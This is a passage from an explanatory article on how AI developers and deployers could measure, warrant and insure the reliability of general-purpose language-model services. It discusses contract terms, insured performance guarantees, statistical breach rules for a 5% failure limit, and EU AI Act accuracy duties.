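The company can help without sharing its conversations. For example, it can send the developer only its mix of disputes, or only the scores and verdicts needed to set a handover threshold. A third party could also receive the company's transcripts and the developer's record of changes in confidence, and give each side only the result.

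### Incentives to shade the result

A developer that measures its own model can get a flattering figure without lying. It chooses the test cases, the rubric and the judge, and more than one choice of each may be defensible. It can also publish results from only the deployments that went well.

Rune Kvist, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), argues for outside testing by comparing it to road safety in Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". AIUC combines a standard for AI agents with independent audits and insurance, and charges less to insure safer systems. An insurer has good reason to audit honestly because it loses money if it approves a bad system. But AIUC has ties to the industry it assesses. Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's founders invested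 in AIUC.

A deployer also can't get a failure rate from AIUC's audits, because the auditors look for faults by trying to make an agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously.

The telephone company's incentives change once somebody else pays for failures. It has less reason to keep its policy documents up to date, and it could save money by passing fewer difficult disputes to staff. Its reviewers might start counting borderline conversations as serious failures. Insurers call this *moral hazard*. The developer also faces a selection problem if it offers every company the same promise at the same price, because companies with unusually hard disputes will be the most eager to buy it.

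A contract can reduce these problems. It can specify the service configuration and require both sides to record any changes to it. A third party can randomly select the conversations to audit. Each side's reviewer can label them, and an independent expert can settle disagreements. The contract can also leave part of the loss with the telephone company, so that the company still gains from preventing failures. These measures cost money, so they make more sense for a bank with millions of conversations than for a small shop.

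### Five offers, from weakest to strongest

A developer can offer a deployer several kinds of help, some of which carry more risk for the developer than others if they turn out to be wrong.

The least risky option is to publish *item-level results*, which a deployer can reweight to match its own mix of tasks without telling the developer anything. Developers usually announce only totals. When a developer releases the test cases, as OpenAI did with some of the GDPval tasks, a deployer can run a model on them and record the results itself.

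*Evaluation tools* give the deployer more help. They might include sample rubrics, an automated judge that gives graded scores, and software that calculates confidence bounds. The developer has to build and maintain these tools but makes no claim about the result. OpenAI's HealthBench has most of the parts for one field, but a deployer would still have to supply its own cases and human labels.

The developer takes more responsibility if it provides *a measured estimate on the deployer's cases*. To do this, it needs a random sample of those cases, the deployer's rubric and reviewers who know the field. OpenAI's work with Penda Health in Nairobi came close to this, but it was a research project, not a service that any customer can order.

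*A bound for a stated profile and version* adds a confidence level and an expiry date to the estimate. It requires a sample large enough for the claim and a model that doesn't change without notice. Anthropic's promise to keep pinned models fixed meets part of these requirements. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms include such a bound.

The strongest offer is *a warranty with a remedy*, under which the developer pays if the failure rate exceeds the limit. It requires everything a bound does, plus an agreed audit, a way to settle disputed labels and money to cover the payments. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer this in their standard terms either. Large customers may be able to negotiate more, since Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both sides sign, but such contracts are usually confidential.

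### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms say

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave it to the customer to judge reliability. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for its use. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must decide whether outputs suit its use and where people should review them. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them. This warning is awkward for a billing assistant, because users ask it about their bills to avoid working out the answer themselves.

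Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" to their documentation. If the documentation gave a failure rate for a stated use, that figure might become part of the warranty. But in the same agreement, OpenAI disclaims any guarantee that the services will meet the customer's requirements or that content will be accurate. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found the same disclaimer in OpenAI's 2026 version.

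Even a customer with a valid claim could recover little. Both developers exclude lost profits and, with some exceptions, limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI's limit remained in the version dated January 2026. The telephone company in the example above pays $6,000 a year. If each serious failure costs it $40 in refunds and staff time, 250 failures in one month would cost $10,000, more than the limit.

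The same figures help explain why developers don't promise more. At a failure rate of 2.5%, compensating the company $40 for every serious failure would cost the developer an average of $1 per conversation, 20 times the price it charges. A warranty that paid only for failures above an agreed limit would cost much less, but its price would still have to depend on the harm a failure does, which differs greatly between a telephone company and a hospital.

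Terms for specialised products offer no stronger assurances. ChatGPT for Clinicians did well in OpenAI's own tests, but OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, describe the company's services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". They tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information. They also warn that output from the company's financial products may be inaccurate or outdated, and make users responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf.

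Both developers accept one substantial risk. If someone sues a customer, claiming that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, the developer will, under certain conditions, defend the customer and pay the damages. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to this promise. The developer is well placed to make this promise because the risk depends heavily on the training data, which the developer chose.

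A reliability warranty with the same exceptions as that promise would lose most of its value. Anthropic won't pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs, from its changes to the service or from combining the service with other technology. The telephone company's assistant combines a model with the company's instructions, documents and account data, so almost any failure could fall under one of these exceptions. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to cover OpenAI's losses from claims about the customer's application. If one of the telephone company's customers sued OpenAI over wrong advice about a bill, the telephone company might therefore have to pay.

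OpenAI also promises to notify customers of an update that materially reduces the functionality of its services. A customer then has five business days to give notice that it is ending the contract. If the telephone company wanted to run the paired test of 600 disputes before deciding, its reviewers would have to spend a total of 120 hours labeling 1,200 conversations within those five days.

### Insured performance guarantees

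Some companies sell AI products with warranties backed by insurers. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, offers this cover through *aiSure* and has sold it in some form since 2018. The seller promises its customers a certain level of performance. If the product falls short, the seller owes them compensation, and Munich Re reimburses the seller. Companies that use AI can also buy cover for their own losses from AI errors, including lost revenue and legal damages.

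In February 2026 Munich Re and Mosaic, a specialist insurer, began offering this kind of cover together. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports an initial limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. The policy pays when measured results show that a model has failed to meet defined performance standards, without a long investigation. It doesn't replace existing policies for outages, data breaches and negligent deployment.

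The seller and its customer agree on the performance standard, which the insurer writes into the policy. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gives three possible standards:

- a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price
- a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects
- a fraud detector that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions

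Before offering cover, the insurer needs historical data that compare the model's predictions with what actually happened.

Armilla, which arranges insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, sells a similar warranty backed by Swiss Re and others. According to Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*, the warranty compensates the buyer if an AI product fails to meet the contract's standards for measures such as accuracy or bias. Armilla also sells liability insurance to developers and deployers.

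The companies that Munich Re and Armilla name as clients sell products with narrow purposes. Munich Re's include MKIII, which assesses loan applications for credit unions, Barker, which values luxury goods, and SeismicAI, which detects earthquakes. If a Barker valuation is wrong, Barker pays the difference and Munich Re covers that payment. None of the named clients develops a leading general-purpose model. But one of Armilla's clients, Accend, sells a risk-assessment product based on a language model, and says that Armilla could offer a warranty on the product's performance. Using a language model in a product therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee, provided that the seller knows what customers use the product for.

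The insurers' requirements suggest why developers of general-purpose models are missing. Anyone can compare a house's valuation with its eventual sale price, but somebody has to label a conversation to establish whether the assistant explained a bill correctly. A new general-purpose model also has no history in the customer's use. The telephone company could ask for cover as a deployer, but it would probably have to build the test suite and collect the labels first, so the insurance would not spare it that work.

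Insurers also have to worry about losses that occur together. Munich Re points out that AI errors are systematic, so a model repeats a mistake until somebody corrects it. A loan model that gets worse affects one seller's customers, but a developer that releases a bad update to a general-purpose model could breach its warranties to thousands of deployers in the same week. A limit of €15 million shared equally among 1,000 deployers would leave each with €15,000.

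### A promise of at most 5% failures

A warranty also has to allow for chance. Suppose a vendor sells the billing assistant to telephone companies and promises that at most 5% of conversations will fail in any way, serious or not. Each month an auditor labels 500 randomly chosen conversations, and the vendor is in breach if more than 25 of them are failures. If the true failure rate is 4%, the vendor is keeping its promise, but the probability of a breach in any month is

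$$\sum_{k=26}^{500}\binom{500}{k}(0.04)^k(0.96)^{500-k} \approx 10.8\%$$

This is about one month in ten. Over a year, the vendor has about a 75% chance of at least one breach.

To avoid this, the vendor can improve the assistant, promise a higher limit or ask for a more tolerant rule. For example, the contract could count a breach only at 34 failures or more, because a vendor with a true rate of exactly 5% would reach that number less than 5% of the time. The two rules compare as follows:

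| True failure rate | Monthly chance of breach, more than 25 failures | Monthly chance of breach, 34 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% |
| 4% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 6% | 80% | 25% |

The tolerant rule protects an honest vendor, but it would miss a vendor that breaks its promise with a true rate of 6% in three months out of four. The stricter rule catches that vendor in four months out of five, but it also penalizes many vendors that keep their promise. The choice of rule can matter as much as the advertised 5%.

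Judging the vendor once a year on all 6,000 audited conversations, with a limit of 300 failures, would separate the two cases much better. A vendor with a true failure rate of 4% would almost never be in breach, and one with a rate of 6% would almost always be. However, customers might wait a year for compensation, and the average could hide a very bad month. A vendor with 75 failures in one month's audit and 15 in each of the others would have 240 for the year, still within the limit.

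The result also depends heavily on the auditor's accuracy. If the auditor wrongly marks just 1% of good conversations as failures, a true failure rate of 4% is recorded as almost 5%. The vendor would then breach the stricter rule in about 43% of months. A vendor should therefore insist on a second reading of every recorded failure, and its customers should insist on the same for some of the conversations that passed. Someone must also pay for the audit, which takes 50 hours a month at six minutes per conversation.

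### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires accuracy figures for certain finished systems, but not for general-purpose models. The Act defines a "provider" as an organisation that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The telephone company would therefore be both the provider and the deployer of its billing assistant, while the developer would be the provider of the model.

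Under *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document the model's testing and evaluation results, but has to show them only to the authorities, on request. The developer must also give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum, listed in *Annex XII*, includes the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture, the formats it accepts and the kinds of data used in training and testing, but not evaluation results or failure rates. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

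The Act requires more for high-risk systems, which include systems for sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, and certain AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 15 sets no number but requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which depends on the system's intended purpose (Recital 74). Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that users can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, they must also state the system's performance for specific groups of people.

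This is close to a conditional reliability claim, although the Act doesn't require a confidence bound or compensation. A company that sells a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model has to state the tool's accuracy, even though the model's developer hasn't stated the accuracy of the model. A developer that sells such a tool itself knows the tool's purpose and has to state its accuracy too. The EU's AI Office then supervises both the model and the tool, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

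The hiring company may need the developer's help to meet these duties. *Article 25* requires suppliers to high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the purpose is to let the system's provider comply fully with the Act. Amendments adopted in July 2026 name AI models among the supplies, and the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) adds fines for breaking this rule. The hiring company could reasonably argue that it needs detailed test results and notice of model changes. But it could hardly demand a failure rate for its own applicants, because the developer doesn't have one.

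The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. These are the dates as they now stand:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Model developers' documentation | 2 August 2025 |
| Stated accuracy and written supply agreements for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
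| The same duties for AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems that are already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that released a hiring tool in November 2027 might therefore not have to state the tool's accuracy for years. If the developer retires the model behind the tool and the company has to install another, it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change.

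The billing assistant is probably not high-risk, because it only answers questions and can't decide whether somebody gets a contract or a loan. If so, these rules don't require anyone to tell the telephone company or its customers how often the assistant fails.

### A comparison with medical devices

Medical-device law has long tied evidence of performance to a stated use. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must state the device's intended purpose and show that the device performs as claimed for that purpose. Evidence that its software does well on medical tasks in general is not enough.

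A 2016 study by Gulshan and others found that an AI system could detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs with high sensitivity and specificity, measured against ophthalmologists' judgements. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) accept this as good evidence for that task. But they argue that it doesn't establish whether the system can guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic, where the photographs may be worse, the patients may differ and important clinical information may be missing. They want regulators to permit reliance on an AI system only within the scope of the evidence.

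The manufacturer of such a system can make a meaningful promise because it has chosen one disease and one kind of image. A general-purpose developer would have to specify the kinds of dispute, the documents and the customers to make a similar promise about billing disputes. It would then be selling something much more like a finished product.

By disclaiming a medical purpose, as OpenAI does in its statement about diagnosis and treatment, a developer may avoid having to prove medical performance, although the disclaimer might not be enough if the developer's advertising suggested otherwise. Under the AI Act too, a system's intended purpose depends partly on promotional and sales materials. A start-up that builds a diagnostic tool on the same model and sells it to clinics claims a medical purpose, so it has to produce evidence of medical performance.
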